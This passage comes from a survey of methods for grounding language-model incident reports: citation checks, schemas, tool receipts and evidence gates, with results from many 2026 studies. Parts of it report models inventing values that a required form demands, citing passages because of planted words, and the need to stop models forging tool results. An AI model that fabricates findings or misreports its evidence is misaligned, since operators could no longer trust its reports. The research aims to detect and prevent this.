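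Similarity takes even less work to measure. It scores how close two texts are in meaning, but it is a poor substitute for support. In the FullCite study, Qwen3-8B's span score on BioASQ was 6 with the prompt alone and 24 after repair, yet the similarity between its claims and quotations fell from 65 to 57 out of 100. Yeginbergen and colleagues point out that a model writes the claim and the quotation together, which probably makes them resemble each other whether or not the source supports the claim. An invented log line could score very well because the model can word it to match the claim.

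A general-purpose model can also act as the judge. In the medical test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and rated whether the quotations fully supported, partly supported, did not support or contradicted the claim. On 70 cases, its agreement with two human reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the 0.85 between the reviewers. Both reviewers co-wrote the paper. Agreement with other model judges was lower, at 0.79 for GPT-5-mini and 0.65 for Grok 4.3, so the choice of judge affects the result.

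Model judges can do much worse on specialised material. When Kabra and colleagues had a model rate whether passages were relevant to Bloomberg employees' questions, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of human experts. Judging relevance differs from judging support, but both require an understanding of the field. If a judge's training data included many releases that exhausted connection pools, it may also accept the claim about the two-line log because it sounds right, even if the quotations don't support it. The medical test gave the judge only the question, the claim and its quotations, which limits the material it can draw on but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

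People make the same mistake if they supply the missing step from experience. To avoid this, GopherCite's raters were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced. The raters rejected about one in six of the passages that people had chosen as evidence, either because the passage did not support the answer or because the answer did not seem plausible.

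People also disagree about which words to quote. In the study by Jarolím and colleagues, two annotators highlighted the shortest evidence for each claim, and their selections had an average F1 overlap of only 48 out of 100. Two models scored 55 and 56 against one set of annotations, counting only the cases where they produced valid output. Low span scores, including FullCite's, therefore don't always mean the model chose bad evidence, because two lines may support a claim equally well and the answer key may list only one.

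Developers can also use a support check to determine when a model should withhold an answer. Menick and colleagues trained a second model to predict human ratings and had GopherCite answer "I don't know" when the predicted score was low. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on explanations. Supported answers were still not always true. On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, GopherCite was rarely truthful, partly because it could quote a page that described a fictional world. In incident work, a model could similarly quote a ticket that contains an engineer's discarded theory.

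### Did the quotation lead to the claim?

A quotation can be genuine and support a claim without having influenced it. To test for this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, answer questions from five retrieved documents. They then copied a few words from a statement in an answer into a document the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The copied words added no real information, so a model that cites the documents it relies on should have ignored them.

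In repeat answers that included the original statement again, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was a random one. It did so 57% of the time when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% of the time when it had cited the document for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison without planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

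With relevant but uncited passages, the planted words changed 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. With passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited 79% to 90% somewhere in its new answer. Those high rates don't show that the planted words attracted citations, because the model had cited all of these passages without planted words. The much higher figures for Command R+ may be due to the different model, the different scoring or both.

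Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. The result fits the agents' training, since their rewards did not depend on which passage they cited.

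Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the planting test. A passage does contain the words once the researchers have added them, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not review individual cases to see how often this happened. The test therefore shows that citations can follow matching words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer.

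The order of the steps matters too. Wallat and colleagues call citations that software adds afterwards unfaithful by design, because the model has already finished the answer. If the model quotes first, the evidence can shape the conclusion, but it may not. For example, a model that favors the release as the cause as soon as it reads the ticket can select lines about the release and then blame the release.

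A more direct test is to change the evidence. Wallat and colleagues argue that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or how the model reaches it. In the two-line log, software could delete line 1 and rerun the model. If the model still gave a release as the cause, line 1 was not necessary for that conclusion.

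## What does extraction into fixed fields add?

A narrative can mix an observation and a guess in one sentence even when every quotation in it is genuine. Structured extraction makes the model enter them in separate fields, so an operator can tell them apart and software can detect a missing entry. The entries can still be wrong or incomplete. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a small model turn 300 accident reports into records of this kind, and it never found more than 7% of the causal links that experts had marked.

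### A small incident schema

A schema lists the fields of a record and the values allowed in each. Models usually return the record as JSON, a text format of named values that other software can read. The table shows a possible schema for incidents, filled in for the two-line log in which a checkout request timed out 45 seconds after a payments release.

| Field | Accepted values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
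| Observation | Text | A request from checkout to payments timed out after 5 s |
| Time | A time or "unknown" | 14:02:55 |
| Component | A service on the company's list or "unknown" | checkout |
| Hypothesis | Text or "unknown" | The payments release caused the timeout |
| Evidence spans | Line numbers with exact text | Line 1, "release 4.8 finished"; line 2, "request to payments timed out after 5 s" |
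| Contrary evidence | Line numbers with exact text, "none found" or "not searched" | Not searched |
| Status of the hypothesis | "Confirmed", "possible", "rejected" or "unknown" | Possible |
| Root cause | A confirmed hypothesis or "unknown" | Unknown |

The hypothesis and the root cause have separate fields so that software can reject a root cause until the record contains a confirmed hypothesis. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) gives an example from maintenance. If a report states that a motor overheated but gives no reason, the model should enter the root cause as unknown instead of naming the cooling system.

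An empty list of contrary evidence could mean that the model searched and found nothing or that it never searched. In this example, earlier timeouts would count against the release as the cause, but nobody has looked for them. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) makes a similar distinction for hospital discharge notes, using fields that separate features a note rules out from features it doesn't mention.

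### Valid records with invented causes

Constrained decoding, which can force a model to quote exactly, can also guarantee that a record fits its schema. At each step, it sets the probability of any next token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others:

new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens

Suppose each possible value for the root cause is a single token, and a model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "release" 0.06, "disk" 0.03 and "network" 0.01. If the schema doesn't accept "unknown", the other three rise to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The release now looks like the probable cause, although the evidence hasn't changed. Software that treats these probabilities as confidence would be badly wrong.

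In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured both format validity and accuracy on maths, science and logic problems. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from open models from 55.7% to 92.2%, but their accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

Some systems explicitly instruct the model to invent a value. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, covers required fields with a fixed list of options. If the model can't find a value and the schema sets no default, it should enter the first option. If an incident schema used this rule and listed "configuration change" as the first cause, the model would record every unexplained outage as a configuration change.

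*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how much the form itself contributes to invention. It showed thirteen models social media posts with the number of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

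| Model | Prose | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a mandatory field can cause a model to invent details. Most of the open models also invented reactions in prose, so the form cannot be the main reason for their errors. Haiku's rate was 0%, but it refused to fill in the form and wrote prose instead, which most software would treat as a failure.

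Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer lets a model fill in a field without inventing something, but five open models rarely used it, even when constrained decoding made it available. In about 200 trials, they never chose it for the mood, the themes or the typical reaction, and chose it only 12 times for the level of controversy, usually after inventing answers for all the other fields.

Usman also used support tickets that lacked a transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 had to pick the customer's mood from a list and invented one in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation from the customer. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write that no quote was available. By the same logic, a mandatory list of root causes is riskier than a text field. A warning in the prompt may not help. When the instructions forbade GPT-5.5 to infer a reaction but the form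 required an answer, it still invented one every time. Usman expects the same results for incident reports but did not test them.

Developers also need tests that reward correctly leaving a field blank, which CloudIR-Bench does not do. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, scores inventing a value and omitting one as different errors. A separate benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (2026), published in July, gives credit for leaving a field blank when the document has no value for it.

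### Three hundred accident reports

The aviation study by Nanyonga and colleagues shows how much a small model leaves out. It used reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for 2000 to 2020. Three co-authors with aviation expertise marked 3,763 concepts in eight categories, such as the phase of flight, human factors, technical factors and consequences. They also marked 467 relations in which one concept contributes to or results in another. The researchers withheld the NTSB's separate statement of probable cause from the model.

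The model, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. Its prompt contained instructions alone, or instructions plus one worked example, four fixed examples, or four examples that software picked from a pool of 12 for their similarity to the report. F1 again combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are correct) with recall (the share of the experts' entries that the model found).

| Examples in the prompt | Concept F1 | Relation F1 | Records that fit the schema | Evidence spans that match verbatim |
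|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72% | 0.00% | 9.7% | No spans |
| One | 30.75% | 6.95% | 53.3% | 51.83% |
| Four fixed | 31.52% | 5.12% | 42.7% | 54.02% |
| Four retrieved | 32.27% | 4.47% | 33.3% | 59.45% |

One example produced most of the improvement, partly because software could read only 71 of the 300 outputs without it. Retrieved examples led to more genuine quotations than fixed examples did, but fewer valid records. Their concept F1 was only 0.75 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.92 to 2.40), so the difference may be due to chance.

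The model was much better at finding what happened than why it happened. Its best F1 was 52% for phases of flight and 46% for consequences, compared with 16% for human factors, 13% for environmental factors and 3% for technical factors. It found none of the nine items in the category for other contributing factors. Better examples might help, since only one of the 12 available examples contained a technical factor.

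Causal relations were harder still. Of the 1,804 relations the model produced across the four methods, 736 were malformed, often because it wrote "RESULT_IN" instead of "RESULTS_IN". Constrained decoding would prevent that mistake, but only 82 of the other 1,068 relations were correct, so most of the errors were in the content. The scoring was strict. If a gust caused a swerve and the swerve caused a crash, a direct link from the gust to the crash didn't count as correct. At first, all three experts agreed on whether a report contained any causal relation in only 65% of the 232 reports with usable separate annotations.

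The schema lists quotations by category, so a record with three hazards and three quotations doesn't show which quotation belongs to which hazard. Linking each quotation to one claim, as in the incident schema above, would make the evidence easier to check.

Nanyonga and colleagues also ran a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 35 of the reports. The first number in each pair is for SmolLM2 and the second for Qwen.

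| Examples in the prompt | Concept F1 | Relation F1 | Records that fit the schema | Evidence spans that match verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% / 46.3% | 0% / 0% | 5.7% / 34.3% | No spans / 78.9% |
| One | 35.7% / 51.4% | 5.4% / 34.6% | 60.0% / 74.3% | 56.5% / 70.4% |
| Four fixed | 36.1% / 49.9% | 7.3% / 24.3% | 34.3% / 80.0% | 58.7% / 74.9% |
| Four retrieved | 36.9% / 48.6% | 1.3% / 27.2% | 42.9% / 85.7% | 62.4% / 75.5% |

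Qwen's results are far better, but they come from the first 35 reports processed, not a random sample, and those reports contain only 77 relations. Both models are also small by current standards. Usman's support tickets suggest that stronger models can do well on simple extraction. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly, but those forms had only three fields, and none was for a causal link.

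### Why 95% accuracy can hide omissions

A much higher figure comes from a 2026 study by Xiang and colleagues, which Nanyonga and colleagues discuss. Xiang and colleagues used language models to build a map of causes from 343 NTSB reports, then checked the results for 50 of the reports. Depending on the model, 95.2% to 95.7% of the causes and 98.3% to 100% of the relations were correct.

These percentages cover only the items that the models generated. If a report describes ten causes and a model lists only two, both correctly, its accuracy by this measure is 100%. With four fixed examples, SmolLM2 entered only one technical factor across all 300 reports. That entry was correct, so its precision was 100%, although it missed the other 153 technical factors.

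The two studies also differ in their inputs. Xiang and colleagues gave their models the official statement of probable cause and had the outputs verified and refined, so their 95% can't be compared directly with an F1 of 32%. An investigator who uses such a map to count engine failures also needs to know the recall, because missed failures would make the problem look rarer than it is.

### Keeping rival explanations apart

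A finished accident report already contains its conclusions, but a record kept during an outage also has to include explanations that may turn out to be wrong. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for keeping such records, which stores five kinds of object for people to review.

| Object | Contents |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An observation, its source and the exact stretch of data |
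| Finding | A statement based on one or more pieces of evidence |
| Hypothesis | A possible cause and its current standing |
| Claim | A part of a hypothesis that an agent can check |
| Assessment | A verdict on a claim: "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient" |

A coordinating model proposes two to four hypotheses and splits them into claims, which specialist agents check against the telemetry. Each verdict counts in proportion to the agent's confidence and the claim's priority. For example, a "supports" verdict with 0.8 confidence on a high-priority claim (weight 1.5) adds 1.2 points. Contradictions subtract points in the same way. The total ranks the hypotheses but is not a probability. The investigation can end as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence.

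Bi and colleagues tested the system on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model. GPT-5.4 scored the results against accounts written by engineers. The control was the same basic system without the parts that weigh hypotheses and claims.

| Measure | Control | JustDiag! |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the diagnosis (out of 100) | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Quality of the process (out of 100) | 44.0 | 50.5 |
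| Completed diagnoses | 65 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Average time | 316 s | 457 s |
| Average tokens | 154,000 | 218,000 |

The process score gives credit for visible evidence, alternatives and contradictions. JustDiag! is built to produce these, so the diagnosis score is the better test. Even that score may favour the system, because GPT-5.4 also received the surviving alternatives and could give partial credit for them. Scores varied between incidents with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a gain of 6.7 points is promising but not conclusive.

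In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the links to evidence lowered the process score from 53.8 to 35.4, but the diagnosis score only from 53.6 to 49.1. A system can apparently write almost as good a diagnosis without showing its evidence, but an operator would find that diagnosis much harder to check. Removing the competition between hypotheses raised the diagnosis score slightly, to 55.8, but ten incidents are too few to support a firm conclusion about this difference.

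One case shows the benefit of leaving a diagnosis open. A flood of connections had overwhelmed a machine and caused disk trouble. The control identified the disk as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag! listed the connection flood as the leading explanation but marked the case stalled, because a check was still needed to rule out the nearest alternative. An operator using JustDiag! would have had the right lead and known it was unconfirmed.

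Another case went wrong despite the extra structure. The engineers attributed the incident to a burst of incoming traffic. JustDiag! attributed it to heavy disk writing and marked the case resolved, having assessed every claim about that hypothesis and found no major conflicts. Its two alternatives were swapping, which moves data between memory and disk, and processor load from ordinary programs. Incoming traffic was not among the three hypotheses, so comparing them could not have led to it.

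### Does filling in a form make a model reason worse?

Diagnosis requires reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether a required format impairs it. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, often did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a set format. Field order was part of the reason. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning in its JSON output, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. Set formats did less harm in classification and sometimes helped. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Flash got better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

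In *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 reply on the blog of .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, Kurt pointed out that the prompts for prose and JSON were different, and that one JSON prompt neither mentioned JSON nor listed the fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). These gains are small, but they suggest that poor prompts caused much of the original loss.

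Later studies disagree about the source of the remaining loss. Lee and colleagues found that six open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when constrained decoding enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing from the request alone. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse in November. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The loss seems to depend heavily on the model, so a company should measure it on the model it plans to use.

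The size of the schema matters too. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard maths problems and a long schema with fields for the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, but it hit the token limit in about half its answers. With four times the limit, it recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit. A schema with just a reasoning field and an answer field did no clear harm to either model. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o from 56.3% to 17.0%, because it left no room for reasoning.

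The evidence on stronger models is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without the long schema at first, but scored only 60% and 63% with it in a later check. Fan attributes that drop to a change in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

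Despite these disagreements, when a required format hurts a model's performance, letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards usually helps. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues found that having the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with open models and reduced it in two. Having the model think before giving a single formatted answer helped in 43 but hurt in 11.

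Developers can also combine free reasoning and fixed fields in one response. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switch on constrained decoding. *Prove What You Can* (2026) puts a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part of the record. This approach was about as accurate as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, or slightly more accurate.

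An incident system could work the same way, with the model investigating and explaining its diagnosis in prose before it fills in the record. Most of these experiments used maths, logic or science questions, and Lee and colleagues expect simple extraction to be affected less. Converting the prose can also introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. If the model writes that a full disk is "one possibility" but the form requires a root cause and has no "unknown" option, the conversion can still record that guess as a finding.

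## How well does checking claims against tool records work?

Software can require each claim in an agent's narrative to cite a stored query result in the tool record, and withhold claims that lack support. In an October 2026 test on questions from a supercomputing centre, this kind of check raised the share of supported claims from 41% to 90%. But the reports were no better overall, and the system still gave unqualified answers to about three-quarters of the questions that called for a caveat or a refusal.

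### Matching claims to stored results

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a simple way to check claims against tool records. The software that runs the tools writes a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one to pass off an imagined tool result as real. The model labels each claim as tool output, inference, outside testimony or the absence of something, and cites a receipt. If the narrative reports five errors and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

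Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The software caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught fewer inferences presented as facts (82.3%), partly because it relied on the model to label its own inferences correctly. It also flagged 4% of the correct responses. Basu reports that the software caught 91% of errors overall, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

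A receipt can show that a number came from a tool, but the number may still be the wrong one for the claim. *REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether a record is fit for a particular claim. One example is the claim that Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, had a scheduled availability of 98.3% in October 2023. The table gives examples of records that would fail each check.

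| Check | A record that would fail |
|---|---|
| System | The availability of a different machine |
| Metric | Perlmutter's utilization, or availability under another definition |
| Unit | A number of hours instead of a percentage |
| Period | The figure for September 2023 |
| Source authority | A remark in a staff discussion instead of the reviewed monthly report |

Whether a tool record is authoritative depends on the claim being checked. For example, a snapshot from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, can show the current queue length but not last month's average.

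### Finding nothing and failing to search

An empty query result is easy to misread. It gives some support to a claim that there were no earlier errors if the query searched the right logs, but none if the query timed out. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that stores this difference with every tool result.

| Outcome of the query | What it can show |
|---|---|
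| Data returned | Possible evidence, once software has checked its scope and source |
| Valid empty result | Possible evidence of absence, but only within the scope searched |
| Invalid or refused request | Nothing about the incident |
| Timeout, overload or other failure | Nothing about the incident |

A tool can fail without returning an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates their ability to spot a wrong value. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a commercial service that returned a success code and no rows when a query used the job type "internship" instead of a term the service accepted. Software would store that as a valid empty result.

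A tool's output can also be misleading. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920 when 4,772 matched, because it fetched at most 20. Another reported that it had searched the full text of a document after scanning at most the first million characters.

Jeffries then gave three verifiers (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) false answers based on such output, such as a statement that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. When the output had one of three kinds of omission, the verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 trials. When the tool's text stated what was missing, they rejected the same answers in all 90 trials. Clearer wording helped much less with a fourth problem, numbers that could identify either a document or a page scan. It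 reduced the share of false answers accepted from 60% to 47%.

A log search that returns only the first 20 errors could similarly lead an incident agent to report 20 errors when there were more, and a check against the stored text would approve the wrong count. The tool record should therefore include the limits of the search and the true number of matches.

### A gate for supercomputing reports

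REPORT-OPS answers staff questions about a supercomputing facility, such as why a machine was less busy than usual in a given month. A language model interprets the question, plans the queries, proposes explanations and drafts the report. The researchers wrote rules that specify what evidence each type of claim needs and which sources may supply it. Software then assigns each required piece of evidence one of five states.

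| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Present | At least one record passes every check |
| Missing | The source was accessible but had no suitable record |
| Invalid | A record is on the right topic but fails a check |
| Conflicting | Suitable records support incompatible conclusions |
| Unavailable | The query failed, or the agent lacked permission |

These states lead to one of three decisions. The system answers if the evidence supports the claim, qualifies the answer if the evidence supports only part of it, and blocks the claim if the central point would be a guess. It can also make different decisions for different parts of a report, for instance giving a machine's utilization but withholding the reason for it.

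One test question asked for the exact username behind a faulty client, a program that connects to a service, in a storage outage on 8 and 9 January 2026. The incident record links the outage to a faulty client of the accounting service but contains no username. The gate should handle the question as follows:

1. The rules require an authoritative record that names the user.
2. The agent searches the incident records and finds only the type of client, which is useful context but doesn't meet the requirement.
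3. The search worked, so the software marks the username as missing. If the database had been down, it would have marked the username as unavailable, and a later search might have found it.
4. Any username would be a guess, so the system blocks the claim.
5. The report explains that the available evidence does not identify the user, and it does not suggest a person or account.

A check for verbatim quotations could miss an invented username if the model attached a real quotation about the faulty client. The gate avoids this by requiring a record that contains the username.

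### More supported claims, but few more caveats

Konate and colleagues built 50 questions from the facility's records and added 18 variants that changed the evidence or the scope of the request. Of the 68 questions, 48 had complete evidence. In the other 20, the evidence was missing (4), from the wrong period (4), from an unsuitable source (3) or contradictory (3), or a tool failed (6). The correct decision was to answer 55 questions, give a qualified answer to 9 and block 4.

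Three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, answered the questions in five configurations. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Large 3 scored each report against a reference answer, and a report passed if its average score was at least 80 out of 100.

| Configuration | Reports that passed | Supported claims | Unqualified answers where a caveat or block was needed | Score for the decision (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
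| Model alone | 4.43% | 24.86% | 75.99% | 45.06 |
| Ordinary document search | 6.43% | 23.55% | 97.44% | 27.46 |
| Document search, answer checked afterwards | 7.02% | 25.61% | 89.75% | 30.55 |
| REPORT-OPS without the gate | 70.42% | 40.58% | 82.05% | 32.86 |
| Full REPORT-OPS | 68.63% | 90.06% | 76.92% | 33.58 |

Most of the improvement in report quality came before the researchers added the gate. The pass rate rose from 7% to 70% when they added their rules for choosing sources and their typed records. The gate then more than doubled the share of supported claims, while the pass rate fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points.

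The gate only slightly reduced the number of unqualified answers given by mistake. Thirteen questions needed a caveat or a block, so three models had 39 chances to make this mistake. The percentages in the table correspond to 32 mistakes without the gate and 30 with it. The F1 score, which weights the three decisions equally, was also poor. A program that answered every question plainly would have scored 29.8, only about four points below the full system. The model alone scored highest on this measure, although very few of its reports passed.

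A report can mislead by omitting a caveat even if all its claims are supported. Suppose someone asks why a machine was less busy in March, and no workload data is available. The report may give the correct utilization and list that month's maintenance, but if it doesn't state that the cause is unknown, the reader may conclude that the maintenance was the cause. Removing unsupported claims can't prevent this, so the software also has to check that the report states what is missing.

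### Explanations depend on the rules

Thirteen of the questions asked for an explanation, so they are the closest to root cause analysis. The researchers gave the models the same evidence in four configurations, each adding something to the one before. The last column shows how often an explanation changed correctly when the researchers altered one relevant piece of evidence, for example by moving an outage outside the period in question.

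| Configuration | Reports that passed | Accurate explanations | Correct response to changed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | 0% | 30.53% | 31.39% |
| Typed records | 0% | 33.95% | 33.89% |
| Relations between conditions added | 33.97% | 51.37% | 41.18% |
| Claim verification added | 41.02% | 55.54% | 38.33% |

The relations, which Konate and colleagues wrote to specify what evidence each explanation requires, provided 17 of the 25 points gained in accuracy. To attribute low utilization to reduced demand, for instance, the system must find few jobs ready to run and rule out stronger explanations such as an outage. A long queue of runnable jobs counts against reduced demand. Claim verification added four more points, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. Even the best configuration responded correctly to changed evidence less than half the time.

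The system can confirm only explanations that its rules cover, and it should qualify or block any others. The researchers therefore tested a way to extend the rules. After a failure, a model proposed one change to them, such as requiring queue data before the system explains a fall in utilization. A person could approve or reject the change but not edit it, and software adopted an approved change only if it passed tests on other questions. Over five rounds, this process corrected 91% of the targeted failures and raised the pass rate on related questions by 9 points.

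Konate and colleagues acknowledge that the same experts shaped both the rules and the test. Both came from one facility's records, so the rules may suit these questions better than they would suit an unfamiliar incident. A second team member reviewed the reference answers, but no outside operators did. The two judges agreed on more than 96% of pass-or-fail decisions, but they used the same reference answers and could make the same errors. All three models were well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

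### DeepFaith and its own measure of success

*DeepFaith*, published in July 2026, applies a similar idea to security reports. Its input comes from two earlier systems by the same researchers. One estimates how far an attack has progressed and chooses a response, and the other selects the events and times that influenced those decisions. LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, turns their output into a short report. Software then splits the report into claims and calculates the share that match the input. If the share is below 0.8, the model writes a new draft.

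| Method | Grounded claims | Hallucinated events |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.72 | 5.2% |
| Model alone | 0.68 | 21.4% |
| Model prompted to reason step by step | 0.75 | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 6.1% |

The full system did much better than the same model alone. The template invented slightly fewer events but had a high rate of missing evidence (22.5%). Its grounded share of 0.72 is surprisingly low, because a template that copies fields from the evidence should produce almost no unsupported claims. The software may have failed to recognise some supported claims, in which case part of DeepFaith's advantage could come from wording that was easier to match to the evidence.

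To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Part removed | Grounded claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Wording that depends on confidence | 0.90 |
| Constraints on the timeline | 0.88 |
| Final check and new drafts | 0.86 |
| Structured prompt | 0.84 |
| Conversion of the evidence into standard text fields | 0.82 |
| Conditioning the model to stay with the evidence | 0.79 |

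Even without the final check, the share of grounded claims was 0.86, versus 0.68 for the model alone. Most of the gain therefore came from how the system presented the evidence and instructed the model. Confidence-dependent wording had the smallest effect, but this measure was unlikely to detect any benefit from it, because it counts only whether a claim matches the evidence.

The paper's main results are weaker than they look. It reports that grounded claims rose from 0.68 to 0.92 and unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08, but the two figures add up to 1 both before and after, so the second result follows from the first. The evaluation also uses the same measure as the final check. If the software wrongly matches a claim to the evidence, the draft passes the check and the evaluation counts the error as a success. An independent review by security analysts would be stronger evidence.

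The threshold is also lenient, because a score of 0.8 allows one claim in five to be unsupported. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with a score of 0.83, which would mean one unsupported claim in six. The rule gives every claim the same weight, so the unsupported claim could be about the cause of the attack or the reason for cutting off a machine.

A fully grounded report can still be wrong because the evidence it is checked against is the output of other models. In the worked example, an attacker steals credentials on one computer and uses them to reach a database server. The upstream model gives a probability of 0.78 that the attack has reached the stage of moving between machines. Even if that figure is well calibrated, the model would be wrong in about one such case in five. The check would then accept a report that repeated the model's error and reject one that named the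 true stage.

### Checking every claim

A stricter gate can check each claim separately instead of averaging over the report. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested one on explanations of credit card recommendations. The model had to declare the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and software checked whether they existed and whether the evidence was the right type. The gate rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

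Many of the rejected claims were probably true. The number check required identical text, so it rejected "2400.0" when the evidence contained "2400.00". In a sample of 24 claims, the majority verdict of three human raters matched the software's only half the time, about what chance would produce. The software also accepted a claim that all three raters rejected, because the model had left the declared fields empty and there was nothing to check. A check limited to those fields can miss an invented cause in the prose.

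Giving Sonnet one chance to correct its errors raised the share of its claims that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number of approved claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. All the claims that still failed cited the wrong type of evidence. An incident system would face a similar problem if a model cited a deployment record for a claim about memory use.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, goes further and requires a formal proof. The model may label a claim "verified" only if Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a derivation of the claim from recorded tool results. Otherwise the system abstains. The system correctly answered all 120 questions in a test about tables, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs correctly answered 114.

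A curator had already translated each of these questions into formal language. When the models did the translation themselves, Claude Sonnet made errors in 3.3% of cases and Claude Opus in 1.7%, and Lean can't detect that a proof answers the wrong question. The method also needs approved rules that connect stored data to statements about the world. Such rules are easy to write for a sum or a maximum in a table, but a rule for concluding from telemetry that a full disk caused an outage would be much harder to justify.

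### Results from live operations

The longest field record comes from CoreSec, which does not use a language model. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) reports that CoreSec has diagnosed more than 700,000 network incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud over three years. Its rules give each source of telemetry a role. Some signals are required, and the system abstains if they are missing or out of date. Of the rest, some are sufficient by themselves, some must agree with other signals, and some can only add support.

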